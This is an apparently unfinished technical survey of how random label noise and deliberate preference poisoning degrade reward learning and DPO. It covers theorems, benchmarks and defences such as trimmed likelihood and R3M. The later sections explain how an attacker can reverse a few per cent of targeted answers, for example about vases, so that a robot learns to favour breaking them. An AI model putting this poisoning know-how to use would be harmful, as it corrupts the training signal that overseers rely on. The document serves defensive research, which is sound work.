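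A flipped answer puts a prompt in the wrong group. Early in training, the model learns roughly the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. Random flips shorten this difference to 1 − 2ε of its original length but leave its direction nearly unchanged, so the boundary between the groups hardly moves. With few answers or loose clusters, random variation hides the shortened difference, and the boundary can end up almost anywhere.

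The theorem covers DPO and several related methods, for a limited number of training steps. Suppose there are N answers and the vectors have d dimensions. The share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly then stays below a constant times e^(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), as long as the flip rate satisfies:

ε ≤ ½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

Here C depends on the angle between the clusters and on the length of training. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), and it allows a higher flip rate when the clusters are tighter or there are more answers. For loose clusters, the number of answers needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors, so it again rises steeply as ε approaches one half.

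Im and Li also prove that the expected error is exactly ½ at a flip rate of one half, and that the curve of error against flip rate has an inflection point there. This follows from symmetry. Flipping 55% of answers has the same effect as flipping 45% and then reversing all of them, so the model makes the opposite choices and the expected errors at the two rates add up to 1. Near a flip rate of one half, the error therefore rises almost linearly.

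Besides N ≥ 25 and d ≥ 64, the formal version of the guarantee restricts φ, half the angle between the clusters. One condition requires cos φ < 0.2, so tan φ must be greater than √24, and another requires tan φ ≤ √(log N). Both can hold only if log N is greater than 24, which takes about 26 billion answers. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to any of Im and Li's own experiments, but it is useful for showing which properties of the data matter.

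It also covers only how often the model picks the better of two responses. The learned rewards in the gamble example rank every outcome correctly, so they would score perfectly on this measure.

The experiments support the general pattern. In simulations with 512 dimensions, Im and Li varied the number of answers from 200 to 2,000 and γ from 1/8 to 2. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates when there were more answers or the clusters were tighter.

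They then fine-tuned Llama models on Anthropic's persona datasets, which consist of statements that express a given trait or its opposite. These have cleaner answers than HH-RLHF, so the added flips are closer to the total noise. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05 and averaged ten runs at each rate. For "willingness to make acausal trades" (bargains with agents that the model cannot interact with), the average vectors of the two groups of statements were 18.3 apart in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy stayed high up to a larger flip rate than it did for "desire to remove safety precautions", where the distance was only 5.1 and accuracy soon began to fall in nearly a straight line.

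The instruction-tuned version of the same model separated the groups more widely and was more robust to flips on both traits. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated them less and did worse. These results cover only two traits and three related models, but they suggest that a question can be clear to people and still be sensitive to noise because the model represents the two sides similarly. Im and Li recommend measuring the separation before training and using a noise-robust method if the separation is small.

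### Noise curves in language-model training

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how noise affects the text a model writes. They used DPO to train T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on summaries and dialogues. A much larger reward model supplied the correct answers and judged the results. They reported the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's response beat the starting model's.

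Below a noise rate of 0.3, raising the noise rate by 0.1 lowered the win rate by less than 10 percentage points. Above 0.4, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 0.45 the win rate was still above 50%, so training still helped. At 0.5, where the labels are random, it fell below 50%, so training made the model worse.

Gao and colleagues also tried some common remedies. Raising β, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model, generally didn't help. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made things worse. Removing pairs with small reward differences discarded more than half of the data, but it still helped when the errors came from uncertainty, because those errors fall mostly on close pairs. It didn't help with random flips, which are just as common on obvious pairs. This filter also relied on the true reward model, which developers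 don't have in practice.

Newer tests match the shallower part of the curve. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO models trained on data with some answers flipped against one trained on clean data, so a 50% win rate means equally good. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of answers flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, a loss of about 6 points for every 10 points of added noise. A reward model judged the responses to 2,000 prompts, and the results are averages over three training runs.

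*CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a safety dataset. Every method got worse as the flip rate rose, and ordinary DPO was highly sensitive. cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline, but their performance still dropped noticeably at the higher flip rates, whereas rDPO's result on film reviews was nearly perfect. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports a similar pattern when the probability of a flip depends on the example. DPO declined rapidly, while cDPO and rDPO were moderately resilient.

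The two tests with random flips flip at most 30% of the answers, which is below the range where Gao and colleagues' curve becomes steep. However, the total error rate may be higher than the share flipped, because some of the original answers may be wrong too. If 20% of the original answers are wrong, flipping a random 30% of all the answers brings the total to 38%.

Mistakes in the original answers might also explain an odd result in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. The paper's method gives less weight to unreliable answers. It beat DPO trained on clean answers, with a win rate of 53.4% when 10% of its own training answers were flipped and 55.1% when 30% were. Random flips can't add information about what people prefer, so part of the advantage must have another source. The method may have corrected errors in the supposedly clean data, or the weighting may lead to responses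 that the judge favours for reasons unrelated to flips.

Accuracy on test pairs can also hide damage to a policy. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), more label noise slightly raised the accuracy of one DPO variant while its win rate declined. The paper's tentative explanation is that noise kept the model from fitting weak preferences too closely. Im and Li's curves show only accuracy, so they may understate how much worse the model's own responses become.

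### Near-ties between policies

However many answers there are, a small error in the reward can also change behaviour abruptly when two policies are almost equally good, because it can switch which of them is best. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a minimal example, in which an agent receives a reward of cx at position x. It should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. Moving c from just below zero to just above it hardly changes any reward, but it reverses the best policy.

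The delivery robot has a similar switching point. With a weight of w on parcels and 1 − w on helping people, Courier is worth 8w + 2 and Balanced is always worth 7, so the two tie at w = 0.625. Moving w from 0.62 to 0.63 changes the best policy from Balanced, which helps 7 people, to Courier, which helps 2. If the true weight is 0.62 and the robot learns 0.63, the mistake lowers the aggregate reward by only 0.04. But the robot would badly violate a requirement to help at least five people, which Balanced would have met.

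*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses the general case. If the reward for each step changes by at most some amount, the value of taking any action and then behaving optimally changes by at most that amount divided by one minus the discount factor, which multiplies the weight of a reward for each step it is delayed. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 per step changes these values by at most 0.1. Although the values change smoothly, the set of best actions can change abruptly where several are tied.

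Xu expects ties to be common in language models, because many responses can earn the same reward. He uses ties to explain failures such as models that find an answer by a shortcut and then invent a justification. This explanation relies largely on reinterpreting other researchers' experiments, so it is less certain than the mathematics.

Penalizing departures from a reference policy, as DPO's training objective does, makes the switch gradual, because a small change in reward then changes the odds by only a limited amount. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that lowering a single action's reward by κ multiplies its probability by e^(−κ/β) before rescaling.

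Suppose the robot chooses between Courier and Balanced at the start of each run, and its reference policy picks them equally often. With β = 0.5, moving w from 0.62 to 0.63 raises the share of Courier runs from 48% to 52%. With β = 0.01, the same change raises the share from 2% to 98%, almost as abruptly as with no penalty.

The penalty also keeps worse options in use. At β = 0.5, if the reference policy chose two options equally often, the new policy still chooses an option that is worse by 1 12% of the time, which could be far too often if that option is dangerous. Xu proves a similar trade-off for entropy regularization, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. The regularization guarantees that small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour, but it sacrifices some return.

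Ahmed and colleagues add pessimism, as Zhu and colleagues do, by lowering the estimated rewards of actions with little comparison data. They also call their method Robust DPO, although it does not use a flip rate. In a small simulated world with safe and risky actions, it violated constraints 73% less often than ordinary DPO and had a slightly higher return (0.609 against 0.570). The reduction in violations depends on the risky actions being the ones with uncertain rewards. If raters had compared a risky action many times and flips had made its learned reward too high, the method would lower that reward only slightly.

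## Why a few wrong answers can mislead a system that asks few questions

With thousands of answers, random flips mostly cancel until the flip rate gets close to one half. A system that asks only a few dozen questions has much less room for error. MORAL is a good example because it learns only the weights on its marginal objectives, and the paper measures how far random answers moved it from the intended balance.

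### MORAL's noise test

Peschl and colleagues ran the test in the Delivery grid. A program played the rater, with an intended ratio of packages delivered, people helped and tiles cleaned, such as 3:1:1. Of two runs, it chose the one whose ratio was closer to the intended one, measured by KL divergence. The researchers tried every ratio that the numbers 1, 2 and 3 can form. Each MORAL training run included 50 questions, and the program answered each one at random with a set probability.

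The error is the same divergence, calculated from the trained policy's average results. If the intended ratio is 3:1:1, a policy that achieves it has an error of 0, one that does equal amounts of all three has an error of 0.14, and one with a ratio of 1:3:1 has an error of 0.44. Only the ratio matters, so 9 packages, 3 people and 3 tiles score the same as 3, 1 and 1. The measure also leaves out broken vases, so the test is not evidence about safety.

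The average deviation was much higher with 10% random answers than with none, and it grew more slowly at higher rates. With 30% random answers, MORAL still came slightly closer to the intended ratios than a version that chose its questions at random and got no random answers. That small advantage could be due to chance. Peschl and colleagues give the results as a graph and don't state, in the paper or its appendix, the number of training runs per setting or the spread between them. For two of their other graphs, they report averages over three runs.

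Error rises most steeply at the start of the curve, so the jump at 0.1 is not a threshold beyond which error accelerates. A rate of 0.1 is equivalent to a flip rate of only 0.05, so on average about 2.5 of the 50 answers are wrong. At a rate of 0.3, about 7.5 are wrong.

We would expect the flattening if a single wrong answer can do much of the damage. At an error rate of 0.1, 92% of training runs contain at least one wrong answer. At 0.2, 99.5% do, so more noise can hardly increase the share of runs affected.

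### How one answer can outweigh several

Peschl and colleagues don't test why so few wrong answers matter, but MORAL's update rule suggests one possible mechanism.

Suppose only two weight vectors are possible, and a question compares A with B. A's aggregate reward is higher by m under the true vector, and B's is higher by m under the false one. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the right answer, A, a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m) under the true vector and 1/(1 + e^m) under the false one. The ratio of these probabilities is e^m, so a right answer multiplies the odds of the true vector by e^m, and a wrong answer divides them by e^m.

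An answer therefore counts for more when the model assigns a low probability to a wrong answer. If the delivery robot's two possible vectors are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), m is 0.6 for two runs that trade one parcel for one person helped, and 4.8 for a Courier run against a Helper run. One wrong answer on the second pair cancels eight right answers on the first.

Suppose the odds start even, and a rater gives four right answers at m = 1 and one wrong answer at m = 6. The odds of the true vector against the false one fall to e^(4 − 6), or about 1 to 7, even though 80% of the answers were right. The simpler likelihood in MORAL's code gives the same odds, because its values for the two vectors also differ by a factor of e^m.

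Allowing for random answers limits this effect. A model in which 10% of answers are random, like the one Christiano and colleagues used, gives the right answer a probability of 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + e^−m) under the true vector, so every answer has a probability of at least 5%.

| Reward difference m | One wrong answer divides the odds by | With 10% random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
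| 2 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 403 | 18 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 19 |

With this allowance, the same five answers leave odds of about 1.9 to 1 in favour of the true vector. When the answers are right, the allowance lowers the odds only a little, so four right answers at m = 1 raise them to 35 to 1 instead of 55 to 1. MORAL's likelihood has no such allowance, and Peschl and colleagues report no run with one, so we don't know how much of the jump it would remove.

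Label smoothing resembles allowing for random answers but works differently. It trains the model to predict each recorded answer with a probability of 0.95 instead of 1. *B-Pref* tested it on a simulated walking task with 500 questions and 10% of the answers flipped, and it helped only marginally. This may be because smoothing barely weakens the effect of a wrong answer that strongly contradicts what the model has learned. If a wrong answer contradicts a learned reward difference of 6, ordinary fitting pushes the difference down with a strength of nearly 1. Smoothing reduces that strength only to 0.95, whereas a model that allows for 10% random answers reduces it to 0.04.

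A single allowance applies equally to all raters. Hosseini and colleagues' method instead learns how much to trust each one. In a simulated door-opening task where one of four raters answered at random, it kept performing well and learned a trust value near zero for that rater.

Discounting surprising answers can also go wrong. *RIME* filters out answers that differ too much from the current model's predictions, which works badly if the model is mistaken. Li and colleagues found that when errors depended on what the clips showed, learning without an explicit filter beat the noise-robust method in most settings.

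### What reward normalization can fix

Because m is a difference in aggregate reward, it depends on the units of the marginal objectives. Peschl and colleagues keep m small by dividing each learned reward by the size of its expert's return, so behaviour like the expert's gets a score of magnitude about 1. If one run matches the first expert, another matches the second, and each scores zero on the other expert's reward, m is at most 1. A wrong answer then divides the odds by at most 2.7.

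Normalization therefore makes the proposed mechanism a less convincing explanation of MORAL's curve. If m were the same for every question, 2.5 wrong answers among 50 would cancel only 2.5 right ones, and the evidence for the true vector would still be overwhelming. The mechanism works only if some questions have a much larger m than the rest.

Such questions could still occur, because dividing by the expert's return sets the scale for behaviour like the expert's, and a run that breaks several vases could score far lower. If the expert's return is close to zero, dividing by it would make the reward larger, not smaller. The hand-written delivery reward could also cause them, because it gives one point per package and the normalization formula covers only learned rewards. The appendix says the marginal rewards are normalized by their optimal values, but doesn't explain how this applies to the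 delivery reward.

The rater program could also contribute. With an intended ratio of 3:1:1, it ranks a run with 3 packages, 1 person and 1 tile above a run with 6 packages, 3 people and 3 tiles, because the first run's ratio is closer. No non-negative weights on those three counts would produce that ranking. Some of the "correct" answers therefore already contradict MORAL's model, and random answers add to the conflict.

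The appendix also mentions multiplying all rewards by a constant c below 1 if the weights settle too early, though Peschl and colleagues didn't need to do this. In the example with five answers, this changes the odds from e^−2 to e^(−2c), so c = 0.1 gives 0.82 to 1. The false vector still leads, but by less, and the right answers lose just as much influence as the wrong ones. Rescaling the objectives separately can change which vector leads, because it changes some reward differences more than others.

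### Choosing questions when some answers are wrong

In MORAL's tests without noise, the deviation fell as the number of questions rose under active querying, in which the system selects its own questions. With randomly chosen questions, 50 gave a worse result than 25. Peschl and colleagues suspect this is because all the questions compare runs of the current policy, which are often too similar for a random pair to be informative.

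They conclude from the noise test that active querying does not make MORAL more likely to settle on poor weights. But the comparison is incomplete because they report results with noisy answers only for actively selected questions. Active querying may lose more from each wrong answer and still perform better overall because it learns more from the right ones.

A selection rule can favour the questions where a wrong answer does the most harm. If MORAL scored pairs with its simpler likelihood and assigned the two vectors equal probability, a pair's score would be (1 − e^−m)/2, which is 0.32 at m = 1 and 0.499 at m = 6. The rule would pick the pair with m = 6, where one wrong answer divides the odds by 403. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both pairs would score 0.5.

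Whether a few wrong answers mislead a system that asks few questions depends on the kind of error. Careless raters make mistakes even on obvious pairs, but raters who are only uncertain rarely do. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs of robot clips with clearly different motion so that people can compare them easily. This should reduce mistakes from uncertainty, but not accidental ones.

Wrong answers can also affect later questions. In the Delivery test, the system asks 50 questions over eight million time steps, or one every 160,000 steps. After a wrong answer, the policy trains on the shifted weights until the next question, which compares runs from that policy. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that drawing questions from the current policy risks getting stuck in a local optimum, and suggest a separate exploration policy for tasks where rewards are sparse.

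Wrong answers are most dangerous when each answer can rule out reward functions for good. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, study a method that discards every reward function that disagrees with any answer. They prove that one wrong answer permanently eliminates the true reward. They instead ask questions in batches and tolerate some disagreement. With batches of 10 and a tolerance of 20%, the method keeps a reward function if it agrees with at least 8 answers in each batch, so it keeps the true reward as long as no batch contains more than 2 wrong answers.

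In their experiments, Xie and colleagues flipped a fixed share of the answers in each batch and normally set the tolerance to match. If each answer instead has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of 10-question batches contain more than the 2 wrong answers that a 20% tolerance allows, and the true reward is still under consideration after five batches only 14% of the time. A higher tolerance helps but requires more questions. On a walking task with 20% wrong answers, a tolerance of 30% worked about as well as 20%, while zero tolerance did much worse.

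### Robot and control benchmarks

Systems that learn a whole reward function need more answers than MORAL, but often get only hundreds or a few thousand. PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm of this kind, first practises varied behaviour without any reward. It then learns a reward from pairwise answers and rescores all its past experience whenever that reward changes.

Xie and colleagues write that PEBBLE loses 20% of its performance at a 10% error rate, citing *B-Pref*. *B-Pref* does test a rater who is perfect apart from 10% flipped answers, with budgets of 500 to 2,000 questions for walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 for robot arms. However, its text contains no 20% figure. *B-Pref* charts the results separately for each task, and its text states only that PEBBLE and an older method "often suffer from poor performance" when raters give wrong answers. The claim that wrong answers reduce performance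 is well supported, but the 20% figure is at best someone's reading of the charts and should not serve as a general rule.

On the benchmark's four-legged walking task, PEBBLE did better when it queried the rater on pairs for which its reward models gave conflicting or uncertain predictions than when it chose pairs at random, even though the simulated rater marked more of those pairs as ties. On the same task, letting the rater declare ties or skip pairs in which neither behaviour was good worked better than requiring a correct choice every time.

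Xie and colleagues provide newer figures for a baseline that learns rewards as PEBBLE does, but plans its actions in a simulator instead of training a policy. The table shows the baseline's average return over five runs.

| Task | No wrong answers | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 |
| Two-legged walking | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 |
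| Humanoid standing up | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 |

A 10% error rate reduces return by 29%, 5% and 20% on the three tasks. The cart task loses most of its return by the time the error rate reaches 20% and then levels off, while walking holds up until 20% and then drops. Results vary widely between runs, though, especially for the humanoid. The comparison also understates the harm, because the settings for 20% wrong answers allowed at least 50% more questions than those for clean answers, for example 800 instead of 500 on the cart task.

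With 30% wrong answers, the batch method scored 111, 417 and 107 on these tasks, 9% to 21% below its results with clean answers. It had the advantage of being given the error rate.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) reduces the influence of single answers in another way. Its method breaks up the compared pairs, combines all the preferred clips into one summary vector and rewards behaviour for resembling it. One wrong answer changes the membership of two large sets instead of forcing a reward difference. The researchers added errors to people's answers on simulated control tasks. Their method's returns stayed stable with up to 20% added errors, while competing methods lost as much as 73% on individual datasets. At 40%, every method got worse. As in the language-model tests, the true error rates were probably higher than the added rates.

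In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), by contrast, all the preference-based methods declined only as the share of wrong answers approached 50%, in tests on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers also checked human answers for two datasets in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, and found that 60% and 55% of them contradicted the task's reward function. They blame this noise for their method's limited performance there. But random answers would contradict the reward function only about half the time, so unless the samples were small, the people were probably judging the clips by something other than the programmed reward.

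## Deliberately misleading answers and the methods that limit their effect

Random errors matter less as answers accumulate, because some push the learned reward up and others push it down. An attacker who chooses which answers to falsify can make them all push the same way, and can target the answers that determine one part of the reward. Falsifying a few per cent of the dataset may then be enough to reverse that part. Several defences provably limit the damage, but each proof assumes something about the raters that can't be confirmed from the answers alone.

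### Why chosen errors do more harm

Suppose we estimate a single number, the reward difference d between two runs, from 1,000 answers that split evenly, so the estimate is 0. If 50 randomly chosen answers are reversed, about half of the reversals add a vote for the first run and the rest remove one, so each run's total typically changes by about 7 votes, the square root of 50. An attacker who reverses 50 votes for the first run changes each total by 50.

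An attacker can also choose which questions to answer wrongly. In the delivery robot example, 60 of the 1,000 answers in a dataset concern broken vases, and d is now the reward for leaving a vase whole rather than breaking it, with a true value of 2. Honest raters favour the intact vase in about 53 of the 60 answers, so the fit gives an estimate of ln(53/7), or 2.02. Random flips at a rate of 5% lower the estimate to 1.68. If an attacker instead reverses 50 of the 53 correct answers, which is also 5% of the dataset, the estimate drops to −2.94, and the robot learns a higher reward for breaking vases than for leaving them whole.

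Far fewer reversals would be enough. Reversing 23 vase answers splits them 30–30 and removes the penalty for breaking a vase. Reversing a 24th makes the estimated penalty negative, after changing only 2.4% of the dataset. Random flips would have to change more than half of all answers to have the same effect. The other 940 answers can't correct the mistake because they contain no information about vases. Robust DPO doesn't help either, since it assumes the same flip rate on every pair.

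The effect of a reversed answer also depends on how much the two runs differ. If the reward is a fixed amount per intact vase, reversing an answer changes its push on that amount in proportion to the difference in intact vases, so one reversed answer about runs that differ by ten vases changes the total push as much as ten reversed answers about runs that differ by one.

### How many changed answers are enough

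The number of reversals an attacker needs depends on how strongly the honest answers pull away from the attacker's target. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a lower bound for DPO with log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, up to rescaling. Let g be the gradient of the clean training loss at the target policy, which measures this pull. To bring the gradient within a tolerance t of zero there, an attacker must reverse at least

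(‖g‖ − t) / (2β)

answers. The vase example shows where such a bound comes from. At d = 0, every answer pushes with a strength of ½, so 53 answers against 7 leave a net push of 23. Each reversal removes 1, which makes 23 the exact number. In DPO, a single reversal can change the gradient by up to 2β.

Collecting more honest answers in the same proportions increases the number of answers an attacker must reverse, but not the share of the dataset they make up. With ten times as many answers, the attacker must reverse 230 instead of 23, which is still 2.3% of the dataset. To raise that share, a developer needs a larger proportion of answers about vases, or more agreement among them.

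Yang and colleagues note that a smaller β weakens each reversal, so more may be needed to cancel a given g. But β also scales the honest answers' contribution to g, so lowering it is not clearly a defence. The bound is also only a necessary condition, because an attacker who can reverse existing answers but can't add new comparisons may be unable to reach a given target at all. Yang and colleagues show that deciding whether the target is reachable is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. A particular dataset may still be easy to attack.

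An attacker who can add comparisons has more freedom. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, assume that this attacker knows the whole environment and can find two options with any difference in features. For DPO with no existing data, the number of added answers grows with the square of the distance D between the target and reference policies' parameters. With a small tolerance, it is about 3.6λD², where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference parameters. If λ is 1, that is about 360 answers when D is 10 and 1,440 when D is 20.

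The lower bound falls by one for every answer already in the dataset, because those answers might already favour the target. With 1,000 existing answers, the bound at a distance of 10 is below zero, so it gives no information.

For systems that first learn a reward and then train a policy, Nika and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of added answers an attacker needs, which grows in proportion to the existing data. Yang and colleagues cite this as showing that an attacker needs many added answers, but fewer than the upper bound might be enough. Yang and colleagues' own lower bound for reversals is better evidence for proportional growth, since g grows with the honest data unless those data already favour the target.

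The number of features also affects how many answers an attacker must flip. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) considers a reward model with n fixed features and N comparisons. The answers affect the fitted reward only through n totals, one for each feature. If there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of answers produce the same reward, and an attacker can choose the set that requires the fewest flips.

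Kusaka and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on how small a successful attack can be, using the part of the change in answers that affects those totals. If the change is unrelated to the features, this part accounts on average for n/N of its squared size, where n is the number of features and N is the number of comparisons. With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, that is 1%. Collecting more answers without adding features therefore leaves more room for small attacks than the size of the dataset suggests.

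Their proofs assume that the attacker can adjust the probability of each answer continuously and that the system trains on exact averages, so real datasets will deviate from the bounds. A developer can still use the bounds in reverse, to estimate how far an untrusted person could move the reward by labelling a given number of comparisons.

### Discarding or capping surprising answers

Some defences reduce the influence of answers that contradict the rest. One is trimmed likelihood, which Mandal and colleagues use. Their algorithm assumes that an attacker has corrupted a known fraction ε of the comparisons. Since the attacker may also have altered the recorded behaviour, the algorithm first rescales the features and filters out suspicious comparisons. It then fits a reward, sets aside the fraction ε of answers that this reward makes least probable, and refits to the others. It repeats the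 last two steps until the fit hardly improves.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents R3M, a method that keeps every answer but allows for a few outliers. R3M adds a separate correction to the reward difference for each answer and penalises each unit of correction by λ, a number between 0 and 1, so most corrections stay at zero. When the current reward makes an answer improbable, the correction grows until the answer's influence on the reward falls to λ. This caps each answer's influence at λ, whereas in ordinary fitting it can approach 1.

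The table applies both ideas to the 60 vase answers. It assumes that trimming removes exactly as many answers as the attacker reversed, all of them about vases, and that R3M uses λ = 0.3.

| Estimate of d (true value 2) | No reversals (53–7) | 10 reversals (43–17) | 24 reversals (29–31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 2.02 | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| Trimmed likelihood | 2.02 | 1.82 | −1.82 |
| R3M | 3.19 | 2.01 | −0.94 |

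With 10 reversals, both defences recover most of the lost penalty. With 24, 31 of the 60 answers favour the broken vase (24 false and 7 honest), and both defences make the result worse. Trimming discards honest answers because they are now the surprising ones, and the learned reward then strongly favours breaking vases.

Both methods can also treat honest disagreement as corruption. Even without any reversals, R3M overestimates d because it caps the influence of the 7 honest raters who preferred the run with the broken vase. Trimming also overestimates d if its value for ε is too high. If it removed 10 of the original 60 answers, it would remove those of all 7 honest dissenters first, and the estimate would rise to whatever limit the algorithm sets.

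In the July 2026 version of their paper, Mandal and colleagues prove bounds on how much expected return their method can lose. These bounds depend on the coverage of the data, meaning how well the compared pairs represent the features that matter. Uniform coverage requires the pairs to vary enough in every feature direction. A low relative condition number requires this only in the directions relevant to the policy the system should find. The generalized coverage ratio concerns that policy's average features, and the proof that uses it also needs the condition-number assumption. The table shows how the bounds depend on ε, leaving out all other factors and allowing a 5% chance that the first bound fails.

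| Coverage assumption | Dependence on ε | 1% corrupted | 0.01% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | ε × e^√(ln(10/ε)) | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| Low relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Low condition number and bounded generalized coverage ratio | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Mandal and colleagues write the first rate as ε^(1−o(1)), which approaches ε as the corrupted fraction shrinks. At 1% corruption, however, the rate is about 14 times ε, which is no better than √ε.

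With uniform coverage, the system can estimate the reward accurately enough to plan with it directly. The other two methods add pessimistic planning. They keep every reward function that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and widen this set as ε grows. They then select the reward function in the set under which the best policy gains least over a reference policy, and train on it. The two methods differ mainly in their planners. One planner returns only a policy and its estimated value, so the algorithm must estimate from noisy values how changing the reward would affect the result. The other also returns the policy's average features, which provide that information directly and improve the rate from ε^(1/4) to √ε.

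The proof for uniform coverage also requires ε, the fraction of corrupted comparisons, to be at most one fifth of the coverage level. Suppose a broken vase changes the features by 1 and the largest possible feature vector has length 1. If 6% of the comparisons are about vases, the coverage level is at most 0.06, so the theorem allows at most 1.2% corruption. In the example, this limit covers the case with 10 reversals, where trimming works, but not the case with 24, where it fails.

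All three results assume that rewards and state changes are linear in known features, that the developer knows ε, and that there is plenty of data. The factors omitted from the bounds can also be large. For example, the √ε bound contains H²d^(3/2), where H is the number of steps and d is the number of features. With 10 of each, and the remaining constants set to 1, the bound is below the largest possible loss of return only if the attacker has corrupted fewer than about 4 in 10,000 comparisons. The bound is therefore useful for describing how the loss shrinks as corruption becomes rarer, but it doesn't guarantee the performance of a system with 1% false answers.

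The theorem for R3M concerns the reward and not the policy. It covers choices with a single step and a finite number of state–action pairs. Let s be the number of outliers, each of limited size, and n the number of answers. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the reward differences, averaged over the compared pairs, is at most a constant times

(s + number of state–action pairs) / n

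If s is no larger than the number of state–action pairs, the error is of the same order as with clean data. The error disappears in the limit only if the outliers' share of the answers shrinks toward zero, so an attacker who always controls 2.4% of the answers violates this condition. The average error over pairs can also be small when the error is concentrated in a few of them. After 24 vase reversals, ordinary fitting no longer recovers any of the penalty, but the average squared error over all 1,000 comparisons is only about 0.26.

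The theorem doesn't show that R3M does better than ordinary fitting, because the two give the same estimate at the penalty it uses. That penalty is 1/n, in a loss that averages over n answers. A small increase in a correction lowers the loss by less than 1/n times the increase, while the penalty adds exactly 1/n times the increase, so every correction stays at zero. The theorem does show that a few bounded outliers do limited harm on average, even to ordinary fitting.

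The evidence for R3M comes from experiments, which use larger corrections. Bukharin and colleagues report that R3M outperformed the standard method on three simulated robot tasks with raters who were uncertain, shortsighted or irrational. It also outperformed ordinary DPO on dialogues and summaries, with and without added random flips. None of these tests included an attacker trying to bring about a chosen policy.

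### Limiting influence before the answer arrives

Trimming and R3M assess an answer by how unlikely it is under the learned model, which fails once false answers have shaped that model. Uncertainty weighting instead depends only on the pair being compared. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a system that learns while it acts. In each episode, the system runs a policy, and a rater compares the resulting trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory. An attacker sees the true answer and may reverse it, up to C times in K episodes.

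Before the answer arrives, the system calculates an uncertainty score for the comparison. The score is high if earlier comparisons contain little information about the features in which the two trajectories differ. If the score exceeds a threshold χ, the system gives the comparison a weight of χ divided by the score. Otherwise the weight is 1. Each reversal then contributes at most χ to the error, so C reversals contribute at most χC. The system enlarges its set of plausible rewards by this amount, which keeps the true reward inside the set with high probability.

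In the vase example, this rule would give less weight to the first few vase comparisons, when a single false answer could determine the estimate. The drawback is that honest answers about a new question also count for less.

Ni and Lai measure regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all episodes. They apply it to conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return in the worst fraction α of runs. Apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms, their bound is:

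(m/κ) × √(K/α) + (m/κ) × C/α

Here m is the number of features and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward differences into answer probabilities. The first term is present even without reversals, and the second is what the reversals add. With 6,000 episodes and α = 0.2, the two terms are equal at about 35 reversals, or 0.6% of the answers. At α = 1, where CVaR is the expected return, they are equal at about 77 reversals. Reversals matter more when α is small because a false answer may concern the runs that make up the worst fraction.

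If C is a fixed share of the answers, the second term grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and the average shortfall may not approach zero. The guarantee also requires the developer to supply an upper limit on C, and the proof no longer applies if the attacker reverses more answers than that.

Ni and Lai tested the method on a two-step task with nine possible controllers, four kinds of attack and 20 reversed answers in 6,000 episodes. When the system was given a model of how actions lead to outcomes, its average total regret was 2,603 to 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that made the same overall allowance for corruption but didn't weight the comparisons. A third version, which ignored corruption, sometimes had lower regret than either, but with 80 reversed answers its set of plausible rewards excluded the true reward in every trial. In these tests, weighting worked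 better than treating every comparison as equally vulnerable, but protecting against corruption didn't always reduce regret.

Collecting answers from more sources reduces only part of the error. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) let M sources judge each comparison. They assume that over K episodes, each source's answer probabilities differ from the correct ones by at most ω in total. Their algorithm's regret is about √(K/M) + ω, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on ω. With 10,000 episodes and ω = 20, increasing the number of sources from 4 to 100 lowers the first term from 50 to 10 but leaves the second at 20.

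In some cases, a method that pools the answers and ignores the deviations has regret of about ω√K, which is 2,000 in this example. These figures omit constants and logarithms, so only their relative size is informative. Shi and colleagues also limit the total deviation of each source, which excludes a rater who reverses every answer. When the two options differ in reward by 2, such a rater's answer probability is wrong by 0.76 each time, which adds up to 7,600 over 10,000 episodes.

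### Trust in each rater, and the complete reversal

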